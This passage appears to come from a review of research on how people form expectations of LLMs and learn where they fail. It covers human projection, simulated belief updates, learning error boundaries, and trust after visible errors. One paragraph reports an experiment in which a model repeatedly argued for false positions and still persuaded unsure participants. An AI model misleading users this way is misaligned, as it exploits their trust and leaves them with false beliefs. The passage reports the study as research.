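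The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. GPT-4 was still the best model at the 90 per cent threshold and fell to last place only at the most extreme setting, where α is 99. At that setting, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a sample of 500 question pairs. Nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to people's average doubt that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. The scores imply that people gave GPT-4 roughly a 62 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly, and Alpaca roughly 61 per cent. A difference of a point or two is little reason to say that one model misleads people more than another.

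The formula also counts beliefs that no one would act on. A person who requires 99 per cent confidence and has 62 per cent would not use the model, so it would not harm them, but their belief still lowers its score.

The beliefs in this test were also simulated. If BERT predicted no change for a pair, the researchers left the belief unchanged; otherwise they moved it towards the average that people had reported after a right or a wrong answer. This procedure removes most of the differences between people. A second scoring formula also put GPT-4 first at 50 per cent and last at 99 per cent, but it used the same simulated beliefs. Each belief was based on a single earlier answer, whereas a regular user has seen hundreds. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the single-answer results could be combined to predict what people conclude from several answers, but they did not test this.

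The result at the 50 per cent threshold is better supported because the differences there are much larger. For low-stakes uses, the more capable models of 2024 matched people's expectations better.

In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether people are better at predicting other people than at predicting LLMs. They used school chemistry questions and simple logic puzzles, and told participants that each answer came from either a person or an AI, without saying which. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy when the answers came from people, but the relationship was less clear for LLMs. Only 15 people supplied the human answers, so the result is tentative, but it fits the idea that people judge AI by rules they learned from judging each other.

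### Human projection

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) develop a theory of human projection, the assumption that tasks that are hard, easy or similar for people are also hard, easy or similar for AI. People who make this assumption judge the AI's competence in an ordinary way, but they are mistaken about which tasks will be difficult for it.

They call the ordinary part the ability model. In this model, an observer supposes that whoever is answering has an overall ability, θ, and that each question has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The observer also treats success on a hard question as better evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy question as better evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. The statistical models behind standardised school tests work in much the same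 way.

Suppose an observer thinks a test-taker is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong test-takers answer 95 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones correctly, while weak ones manage 80 and 15 per cent. After one correct answer, the observer should raise the probability that the test-taker is strong from 50 per cent to about 54 per cent if the question was easy, and to 80 per cent if it was hard. After one wrong answer, the probability should fall to 20 per cent if the question was easy, and to 32 per cent if it was hard.

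| What the observer sees | Chance that the test-taker is strong | Chance of success on another hard question |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 37.5 |
| Easy question, right | 54 | 39 |
| Hard question, right | 80 | 51 |
| Hard question, wrong | 32 | 29 |
| Easy question, wrong | 20 | 24 |

When a test-taker gets an easy question right, people barely change their estimate of what else it can do, but they lower that estimate sharply when it gets one wrong. This reasoning is sound if the test-taker is a person.

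The mistake comes in when the observer judges an AI. Each question now has two difficulties, δ_H for people and δ_A for the AI. People can sense the first but not the second, so they use a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A.

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0, where the observer knows what is hard for the AI, to 1, where the observer assumes that the same things are hard for the AI as for people. At 1, the observer will see a failure on a question that looks easy to people as strong evidence that the AI is incompetent, even if the question was hard for the AI.

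The theory could also explain the results of Vafa and colleagues. People may leave most estimates unchanged because they think of ability as belonging to a field, so they take skill at physics as a sign of skill at mathematics but not at literature.

### What people expected of ChatGPT in mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the theory with 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82 per cent of the problems correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the average adult. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so how hard a problem was for people did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

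In December 2023, 911 participants each tried ten of these problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved them. They were paid for accuracy. They expected it to solve about 90 per cent of the easiest problems and 65 per cent of the hardest, which overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Another 222 participants made the same estimates about a randomly chosen person, and their estimates fell from about 85 per cent for the easiest problems to 30 per cent for the hardest. Difficulty affected expectations of ChatGPT about half as strongly as expectations of people.

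The weaker effect might mean that participants projected only part of the difficulty onto ChatGPT, but Dreyfuss and Raux found another explanation. As problems got harder, the participants with the highest opinion of other people's mathematics lowered their estimates for people at almost the same rate as estimates for ChatGPT fell. Participants may therefore have treated ChatGPT as a person who is very good at mathematics.

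The researchers then showed participants how ChatGPT had done on one problem and asked them to reconsider its chances on a different, hard one. Their expectations changed in the direction the theory predicts. Success raised expectations more if the first problem was hard for people, by 1.6 percentage points for every 10 points of difficulty. Failure lowered expectations less if the first problem was hard, with the drop shrinking by 0.8 points for every 10 points of difficulty. The researchers could only guess why difficulty had a smaller effect after failures than after successes.

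The participants' estimates were inaccurate, but nobody had told them how ChatGPT's results varied with difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error. They argue that a person who knows little about an AI needs a starting point, and that someone who ignored human difficulty and learned about each kind of task separately might take much longer to discover what the AI is good for.

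### Sixty decisions about whom to ask

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection can survive experience, because people who believe in a single level of ability tend towards all-or-nothing choices. Suppose a firm that projects completely gives an AI only its hard tasks. If the AI does better than the staff, the firm concludes that the AI has more ability and must be better at the easy tasks too, so it hands those over as well. If the AI does worse, the firm stops using it altogether. In their mathematical model, using the AI for only one kind of task is never a stable choice for such a firm, even when it is the most profitable one. Using no AI is always stable, because a firm that never tries the AI never sees evidence against its low opinion of it.

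They tested this in August 2024 with two pools of mathematics problems. People solved 78 per cent of the easy pool and 23 per cent of the hard pool, while the AI solved 66 per cent of each. Participants decided 60 times, 30 for each pool, whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and after each decision they saw whether their choice had succeeded. Finally, they chose who should do ten more problems from each pool. The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

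Half the participants saw an AI called Morgan, which had a humanlike logo and typed out its answers like a chatbot. The others saw the same AI described in impersonal language as a "black box". The researchers expected the plainer presentation to reduce projection. In the final decision, 34 per cent of the Morgan group gave all the problems to the AI, compared with 15 per cent of the black-box group. In the Morgan group, 55 per cent made the best choice, compared with 73 per cent in the black-box group.

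The 34 and 15 per cent represent about 20 of 59 people and 9 of 58. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box group also had less over-adoption but was no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that sample had misjudged which pool was harder for people, so they repeated the experiment with the pools labelled "grade school" and "high school". The black-box presentation also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, though the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers allowed for this.

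More than half of the Morgan group chose to split the work, which someone who projected completely would not do. Most participants had evidently learned that the AI was better at one pool than the other. Those who gave the AI everything gave up few right answers. Over the final 20 problems, the best choice would produce 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI and 10.1 for giving everything to people. The researchers had chosen success rates that would make over-adoption likely, and it was tempting partly because the first two totals were close.

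### One question, two useless answers

The last of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments comes closest to the problem of paraphrase. It used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a parent's question with a stock of prepared questions and shows the existing answer to the best match. People at the website have checked these answers, so when Dewey fails, the parent usually gets good advice about something else.

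The researchers searched about 2,200 real conversations for pairs in which two parents had asked the same question in different words and Dewey had misunderstood both. Other parents rated how useful the answers were, and how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question in the same way. The researchers chose five pairs in which the two answers were about equally useless, but one misunderstanding was much more reasonable than the other. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or advice on the best brand of baby food.

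In the experiment, 905 current or expectant parents read five conversations with the chatbot Dewey. The first three contained useful answers and were the same for everyone. The last two contained useless answers, and the researchers randomly assigned each parent to see either forgivable or absurd ones. Parents lowered their estimates of how often Dewey would be right in both cases, but by 80 per cent more after the absurd answers. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen forgivable mistakes, 49 per cent chose the chatbot, compared with 39 per cent of those who had seen absurd ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 per cent of the forgivable group (about 15 people) and 1.3 per cent of the absurd group (about 6) used it.

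A parent's wording can therefore affect trust even when it doesn't affect whether the answer is right. Both wordings in a pair led to useless answers that a benchmark would have scored zero, but the chatbot seemed to one parent to have nearly understood and to the other to understand nothing. Dewey chooses its answer by measuring how similar two texts are, and its measure differs from a human reader's, so an absurd mistake is weaker evidence of its general quality than the same mistake would be of a librarian's. Most of its answers were very useful.

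The experiment is limited evidence about LLMs in general. A chatbot that looks up prepared answers fails differently from one that composes them. Participants also read other people's conversations, and none saw both wordings of a question, so none could notice that wording mattered. The parents' reaction may also have been reasonable, since someone who doesn't know how Dewey works could take advice about baby food as a sign that something is badly wrong.

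Neither Dreyfuss and Raux nor Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a model is to answer the same question correctly when it is reworded, though that question bears most directly on paraphrase. After a right answer, people would presumably put the chance very high, and they would usually have been right about GPT-4.1 in the tests by Faghih and colleagues. Inferences from one puzzle to the next, or from one subject to another, leave much more room for error.

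### Is what is hard for people also hard for AI?

Projection misleads people only to the extent that the two kinds of difficulty differ. They were unrelated in the mathematics experiment, but it tested only one model from 2023 on one set of problems. Later studies mostly find them related, with large exceptions.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) provides the clearest case of agreement between people and models. Arthur compared the answers of 120 people with those of eight models, seven of which write out their reasoning before answering. The 160 items tested abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for something. Each item gave the beginning and end of a short story and two possible explanations of what happened in between. The share of models that got an item right correlated with the share of people who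 did, at r = 0.668, after allowing for item length. People were right 85 per cent of the time on items that at least three quarters of the models got right, but only 49 per cent of the time, no better than chance, on items that at least three quarters of the models got wrong.

A user who expected these models to fail on the items people find hard would make fairly good predictions. Still, a correlation of 0.668 accounts for only about 45 per cent of the variation between items, and it describes eight models together, while most users have only one. Some of the agreement may also come from items with debatable official answers, which would be hard for both people and models. An item may be debatable if people choosing between two answers do no better than chance.

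Results on word puzzles are more mixed. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on 200 Dutch puzzles and grouped them by how many of three human judgements were correct. Models generally did better on the puzzles that people found easier. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18 per cent of the puzzles that all three judgements got wrong and 47 per cent of those that all three got right. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5 per cent of the puzzles that all three got wrong. A user who assumed that this model would struggle with the same puzzles as people would greatly underestimate it.

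The opposite error appears in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), which tested models on puzzles with spelling rules. The puzzles that were hard for people were again, to some extent, hard for models. Yet models missed common words such as "data" and "papa", which people found easy, more than 92 per cent of the time. They missed "loll" 98 per cent of the time, while 83 per cent of people found it. Difficulty also tended to match more closely between models than between any model and people, which suggests that many of these unexpected failures are shared. Switching to another chatbot might therefore not help a user who has run into one.

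To warn users that a question is harder for it than it looks, a model would need some idea of how hard the question looks to them. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models were poor at estimating how difficult test questions are for students. GPT-5's estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1, and advanced models tended to overestimate what students could do.

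In an influential 2024 study in Nature, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported that the models of the time did better on tasks people considered easier, but that users could not count on them to avoid failure at any level of difficulty, even the easiest. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the easiest mathematics problems in 2023. Those models are now several generations old, and failures on easy questions have become rarer. On Humanity's First Exam, the best models were right at least 96 per cent of the time on a single try. If people still expect a 90 per cent success rate on easy problems, they may now underestimate the best models on tasks where they used to overestimate them.

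### Have people's expectations changed since 2024?

Vafa and colleagues expected the human generalization function to change as people became more familiar with LLMs, and called for the survey to be repeated. Nobody appears to have done so. When the survey was done, the public had a year or two of experience with chatbots, and it is not known whether people now draw different conclusions from the same answers.

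Newer experiments show that people still carry expectations from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 Americans work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. They scripted its answers to be right 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time respectively. Participants did ten trials of each task, in varying order, and were told after each trial whether the AI had been right. For every 10 percentage points higher that participants rated the AI's chance of being right at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

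Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, since the same system performs all the tasks, and people who know little about it may reasonably expect its success rates to be related. That expectation was misleading in this experiment because the researchers had set the three success rates independently.

The carry-over may be consistent with the 2024 survey, in which most pairs of questions changed no beliefs. Participants in the newer experiment had seen ten results before they changed tasks, while those in the survey had seen one. People may conclude nothing about travel questions from a single answer about grammar, but still form a low opinion of the whole system after a run of bad answers.

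In a second analysis of the same data, *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that 67.3 per cent of participants' reported beliefs did not change after feedback, even though the feedback concerned the task they were about to continue. Some participants may have changed their minds slightly without bothering to move the slider. If so, some of the unchanged estimates in the survey may also reflect how people fill in forms rather than a judgement that two questions were unrelated.

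Participants in the newer experiment also changed their reports somewhat more readily after the AI failed than after it succeeded, as in 2024. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) also found that people used an AI less after seeing more errors. The stronger reaction to failure has therefore probably lasted, but the experiments differ too much in design to show whether it has grown or shrunk. Participants in the newer experiment were also slow to revise their beliefs within a task, which is relevant to whether long use can teach people where an AI is reliable.

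## Can users learn from experience where an AI is reliable?

People can learn where an AI fails if its errors follow a simple, visible rule and they soon find out whether each answer was right. Failures that depend on wording follow no visible rule, and people who use chatbots often don't find out that an answer was wrong. Even users who check every answer need more results to learn this than most would think to collect.

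### What a run of good answers shows

Suppose a user tries ten different wordings on a model and gets ten right answers. If the model's true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance is about one in twenty when the failure rate is 26 per cent, so the user can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 26 per cent. The table gives the corresponding limit for error-free runs of other lengths.

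| Right answers in a row | Highest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

A single failure raises the requirement. To get below 5 per cent with one wrong answer, the user needs 93 tries instead of 59.

The calculation makes three assumptions that engineers know from testing safety software and that Zhao (2026) applies to LLMs in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. The tests must be independent draws from the requests the user will make, the system must stay the same, and the user must judge each answer correctly. Ordinary use tends to break all three. For example, a user who notices only half of a model's errors could see 59 apparent successes in a row and still not rule out a true failure rate of nearly 10 per cent.

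What a user learns from the ten tries also depends on what they have in common. A user who words one question about parking fines ten ways learns about that question but little about the next one, while a user who puts ten different questions into a favourite template leaves other wordings untested. Zhao therefore separates how often people make a request from the ways they word it, and argues that testing one standard prompt cannot establish the risk across all those wordings. A user who asks ten real questions in whatever words come to mind samples a range of both questions and wordings.

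The result then applies to that user and may not apply to others. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. A user who asked four questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see GPT-4o succeed about 84 per cent of the time, while a user with the opposite mix would see it succeed about 62 per cent of the time.

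These limits apply to a user who starts with no other information. Someone who already has good evidence that a model rarely fails on a certain kind of question can reasonably run fewer tests of their own.

### Rewording until it works

Many people reword a request when the first answer is bad. Suppose each wording has an independent 60 per cent chance of working, and a user tries up to three. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. The user will remember getting what they wanted nearly every time, even though each new wording still has only a 60 per cent chance of working.

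The user could avoid this mistake by measuring success per attempt instead of per problem. They make 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 attempts per problem on average and solve 0.936 problems, so their success rate per attempt is 0.936 / 1.56 = 0.6. Few people count their attempts. The remembered figure of 94 per cent accurately describes how often the user and the model succeed together, but it misleads a user who sends a single prompt and acts on the answer.

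Rewording also helps only if the user can recognise a bad answer. A programmer can run the code and see it crash, but a person asking about a drug interaction may have no reason to try again. Someone who stops after one attempt gets a correct answer 60 per cent of the time.

### Gans's model of patchy knowledge

The bridge in the first section, with its 2-metre and 8-metre spans, comes from an economic model by Gans. In the model, tasks lie along a line. At scattered "knowledge points" the AI knows the right answer, which is a number, and between two of these points it interpolates, drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. The true answer meanwhile wanders at random between them, as a Brownian motion (a path made up of countless tiny independent steps). For a task at x between knowledge points a and b, the AI's expected squared error is

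σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x)/(b − a).

The error is zero at each knowledge point and largest halfway between two neighbouring points. It is 0.5 in the middle of a 2-metre span and 2 in the middle of an 8-metre span. The average error over a span is one sixth of the span's length.

The benefit of using the AI on a task is 1 − σ²(x)/q, where q is larger when mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. Gans first considers a "blind" user, who can't tell one part of the line from another and must use the AI for everything or nothing. If q is 1, this user should adopt the AI only if the average span they experience is no longer than 6 metres. The bridge's spans average 5 metres, which looks safe, but the average a walker experiences is 6.8 metres, so this user should not adopt the AI.

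A user who knew where the knowledge points were could benefit a good deal from an AI that is not worth using blindly. Gans's formulas imply that this user could rely on the AI throughout every 2-metre span and within about 1.2 metres of each end of an 8-metre span, which together make up roughly 43 per cent of all tasks.

In the full model, the knowledge points fall at random with average density λ, so the average gap is 1/λ. A randomly chosen task falls in a gap that averages twice that length, 2/λ, because long gaps take up more of the line. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The average squared error is then 1/(3λ), and a blind user should adopt the AI only if q is at least that large.

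Gans treats a more capable model as one with more knowledge points. Doubling their number on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves the average error, but a walker still covers 80 per cent of the distance on the longer spans. He uses this to explain why benchmark scores can rise while surprising failures persist. But the unevenness may stop mattering to a particular user. With q still at 1, even the middle of a 4-metre span is good enough, so that user can safely rely on the AI everywhere.

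### Which conclusions depend on the assumptions

The inspection paradox can occur even when knowledge points aren't randomly placed. For any spacing, the average gap a user meets is the plain average times (1 + CV²), where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. The bridge has a CV of 0.6, so the average gap met is 5 × 1.36 = 6.8. Random placement makes the CV equal to 1, which doubles the average. If the points were evenly spaced, a user would meet exactly the average gap.

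The claim that unevenness survives improvement is more fragile, because it assumes that developers add knowledge without regard to where the gaps are. Adding one point in the middle of the 8-metre span would reduce the experienced average from 6.8 metres to 3.6, while adding it in the middle of the 2-metre span would reduce the average only to 6.6. Gans therefore recommends filling the longest gaps first. Developers who collect their models' failures and train on them are doing something like this, so real models may become more even as they improve.

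The bridge model also fits paraphrases less well than it fits related tasks. In the model, an AI makes errors because the true answer changes from one point on the line to the next. Two paraphrases have the same true answer, so an AI that placed them side by side and interpolated between them would make no errors. The model is a good description of an AI that handles one tax rule well and the next badly, but it does not explain why an AI handles the same rule well in some wordings and badly in others.

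### How fast could anyone learn the map?

Later in the paper, Gans drops the bridge and lets reliability vary in any way across prompts, including across wordings. The user tests the AI one prompt at a time, sees a noisy measure of its error, and draws conclusions about prompts that seem similar. A user who thinks that changing a few words makes no difference will therefore apply one result to every paraphrase, perhaps wrongly.

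Gans takes an ideal learner who always tests the AI where they are most uncertain. After t tests, beyond a starting period t₀, the learner's greatest remaining uncertainty is at most

4σₙ²γₜ/(t − t₀).

Here σₙ² is the noise in each check and γₜ is the most the learner could find out about the whole map from t tests. The bound shrinks much more slowly when prompts can differ in more ways. For one fairly rough kind of map, halving it takes about 2.8 times as many tests if prompts differ in only one respect, and about 64 times as many if they differ in ten. This would help explain why people can find dependable prompts for a narrow, repetitive job but not for open-ended work.

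Gans overstates the result by calling it a "speed limit" on mastery. The formula limits how uncertain the ideal learner can remain, so it guarantees a minimum pace of learning but doesn't rule out faster learning. A better reason to expect slow learning is that real users don't behave like this learner. They rarely test an AI on purpose where they think it will fail, and if they stop using it for some kind of task, they get no further evidence about that task. Dreyfuss and Raux's firm that never tries the AI can't learn for the same reason.

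*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) describes an analysis by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may also never learn whether it is better than they are, because they check its work selectively and explore too little. For example, a supervisor who overrules the machine often never learns what would have happened if they had followed it.

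### Learning where Marvin fails

The best direct test of whether people can learn an error boundary is a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues. Workers recruited online watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line and labelled each one as defective or not. An AI called Marvin recommended a label. The worker could accept it, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a "compute" button that gave the correct label but earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned more on average than pressing the button only if Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right. Bansal and colleagues assigned the correct labels at random, so workers could learn when to trust Marvin but not how to do the job themselves.

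In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. One worker first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones, and briefly went back to trusting it on small red ones. After about 45 rounds she had worked out that colour was irrelevant, and from then on she made almost no mistakes.

Workers scored higher when a single combination of features, such as red and square, predicted Marvin's errors than when two combinations did. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. Random exceptions also made learning harder. When Marvin was always right on objects that didn't match the rule but wrong only 85 or 70 per cent of the time on those that did, workers still improved steadily. When it was wrong 85 per cent of the time on matching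 objects and 15 per cent of the time on the others, the share of workers who made the best choice stayed close to 50 per cent.

That last condition most resembles a model that is sensitive to wording, because a user will meet exceptions on both sides of any rule they think of. However, the result may reflect the payments as much as learning. Outside the rule, accepting Marvin's label earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin was always correct in those cases, so workers who gave up and pressed "compute" every time lost very little.

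The experiment probably overstates how well people learn in everyday life. Workers saw the outcome of every round, the objects had only a few features, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers as likely spam. Each condition began with only 25 people. Researchers have seldom compared patterns of error since. One exception is *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society.

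### Sixteen rounds of trivia

Real AI systems have more complicated strengths than Marvin, and people come to them with expectations. In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI, and two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The researchers had chosen AI systems that matched the human partners' accuracy on each topic.

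Participants who never saw the scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, but expected another person to get only 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. At the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

Participants noticed that the AI was better at some topics than others. But they expected skill in one topic to go with skill in the others much more for the AI than for a person, although the true pattern was about the same for both. When the weaker AI systems scored badly, participants lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates were already too low. After 16 sets, they still underestimated how far the AI's best and worst topics were from its average.

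Participants had seen only four sets on each topic by then, and only total scores, so they couldn't study which questions the AI had missed. More detailed feedback might have taught them more. The systems were also early language models, and few participants could have had much experience with chatbots. Still, participants received the same amount of feedback about human partners and formed a more accurate picture of how those partners' abilities varied.

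### Recent results count for too much

People are slow to learn even an AI's overall reliability, which should be easier to learn than where it is strong and weak. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 260 students classified ships with advice from an automated system. After each of 120 to 160 classifications, students learned whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that the next advice would be right. The system's reliability usually changed partway through without warning, for example from 90 to 75 per cent. The students' estimates moved towards the true figure but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. The most recent result also had a large effect on their estimates.

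Giving extra weight to recent results makes sense if a system may have changed, but it limits what a person can learn about one that hasn't. In a common model of this kind of learning, the delta rule, a person moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result. If the fraction is one tenth, then even after hundreds of results the estimate is only as precise as a plain average of 19, so the person would never accumulate the equivalent of 59 successes.

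Feedback still helps. In the experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants became warier of a model after learning that it had argued for a false position in four consecutive rounds. But when they had been unsure of their own answer, it persuaded them 61 per cent of the time, while a helpful model persuaded people 67 per cent of the time. Users who don't get quick, accurate feedback would have even less reason to adjust their trust.

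### How people test chatbots

Outside the laboratory, users decide for themselves what to test. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira and others, 2023) examined how people without AI expertise try, and fail, to design prompts. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studied "vibe-testing", in which people judge a model informally by trying their own prompts. It drew on a survey of 51 volunteers and 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and YouTube. Of the volunteers, 82 per cent had tested models this way, most often by trying tasks from their own work or comparing two models' answers side by side. Some also repeated a prompt to see whether the answer was stable, set deliberately vague tasks, or kept a few favourite test prompts.

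People learn different things from these habits. Tasks from a person's own work come close to the representative sample that Zhao's calculation requires, as long as the person keeps count and checks the answers. Deliberately difficult prompts reveal faults but make them seem more common than they are. Trying the same favourite prompt on every new model allows a fair comparison between models but tests only one wording. Nearly all the volunteers had technical backgrounds and used AI every day, so the general public probably tests AI less, and less systematically.

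Other people's tests may not transfer either. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote programming questions to suit four imaginary users and had AI judges choose between two models' answers from each user's point of view. For a beginner, the win rate between GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B rose from 3 per cent with the original questions to 77 per cent with the personalised ones. With neutral rewordings, it was 6 per cent. The judges rated helpfulness as well as correctness, so the result does not measure reliability, but it is a reason to be cautious about reviewers' verdicts based on their own prompts.

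### When using AI makes beliefs less accurate

Practice can even make a mistaken belief worse. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (May 2026) reported three experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, with 2,691 American participants doing short tasks such as adding two numbers or finding a spelling mistake. People expected a chatbot's help to save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. On the easiest tasks it made them 10 seconds slower, because typing a prompt and reading the reply took longer than doing the work.

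In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 592 people to start by doing tasks with AI, doing tasks without it, or filling in a questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had started by working alone. Working alone was faster, but those who had started with AI were less inclined to agree that it was.

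The researchers measured participants' beliefs about time rather than about whether answers were right, and they did so after only two tasks. Some participants may have just carried on as they had started. But the experiment shows how people can fail to learn from experience. Someone who adds two numbers with a chatbot sees that the job got done, but not how long it would have taken without one. Similarly, someone who gets a good answer doesn't see what the model would have written if they had worded the question differently.

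## Does inconsistent performance make people trust AI too much or too little?

Inconsistent performance can make people trust AI too much or too little, depending largely on whether they can see the inconsistency. People who see an AI fail or contradict itself rely on it less, sometimes less than they should. People who see one fluent answer usually accept it, and they can't tell whether rewording the question would have changed it. Experiments directly support the claim that visible failures and contradictions reduce reliance, but the claim that hidden wording effects lead to overtrust is partly an inference.

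### After a visible failure

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people stop using a simple algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes, and judge it more harshly than they would a human adviser. Chiara Longoni and colleagues reported in 2023 that people generalise one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalise one person's failure to other people. If chatbot users react this way, someone whose wording gets a bad answer might give up on chatbots altogether, even though rewording the question would have worked.

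Other researchers have found people preferring algorithms to human judgement, but most of this work concerned tools that gave simple recommendations. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues used a generative tool that draws diagrams from written prompts. Their 577 American participants first watched it make ten attempts. Each time, they saw a sketch of the diagram someone wanted and the prompt for it, and earned 10 cents if they correctly guessed whether the tool would succeed. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of the error rate, which made the failures hard to miss.

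Participants next bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them. The last column shows what someone would bid if they cared only about average winnings and expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration.

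| Errors in ten attempts | Mean bid | Bid implied by the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

Participants bid less than the tool's record seemed to justify, and the shortfall was largest when the tool was most reliable. The low bids suggest undertrust, but they could also reflect risk aversion, the effort of writing a prompt, or participants' doubts about their own prompts. The change between rows is easier to interpret. Bids fell by 6 cents where the success rates implied a fall of 20 cents, so participants responded to reliability, but weakly.

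The researchers had expected errors on easy tasks to put people off more than errors on hard ones, as Dreyfuss and Raux's work on unhumanlike mistakes would suggest. Mean bids were 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 cents after hard-task errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they had designed the experiment to detect differences of about 5 cents, nearly as much as bids fell when the number of errors rose from one to five. The experiment therefore can't rule out a difference of 3 cents, which is about how much two extra errors lowered bids.

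The kind of error also seemed to matter to some people. Relative to their starting opinions, participants who saw errors on easy tasks ended up rating AI slightly less useful than those who saw errors on hard tasks. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five errors on easy tasks lowered bids more than five on hard tasks. The researchers found this last result by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs to be replicated, but it would make sense if newcomers judge an AI more as they would a person.

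### Unexpected errors and unpredictable errors

Anthis and colleagues propose that people's reactions to a jagged frontier depend on alignment, which is how well the frontier matches what the user expected, and clarity, which is how certain the user is about where the frontier lies. A calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's, since it is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. In the experiment, failures on the simplest diagrams were unexpected, but participants could notice them about as easily as failures on the most complex ones, so both groups could see where the tool went wrong.

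When an AI's success depends on wording, users don't expect its failures and can't easily see a pattern in them. Anthis and colleagues predict that errors tied to an inconspicuous feature, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, would reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do, but they have not yet tested this.

The prediction assumes that people notice the errors, even if they can't explain them. Anyone can compare a finished diagram with the sketch, but chatbot users often miss a wrong answer. When they do, an unclear boundary between what the AI can and can't do might not reduce their reliance on it.

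### When answers contradict each other

Users who can't check an answer may still notice that two answers disagree. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed each person one, two or three passages written with GPT-3.5. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. Among participants whose first answer differed from the AI's, 54 of 57 switched to its answer when they saw only one passage or passages that all agreed. When three passages split two to one, 38 of 54 switched to the majority answer.

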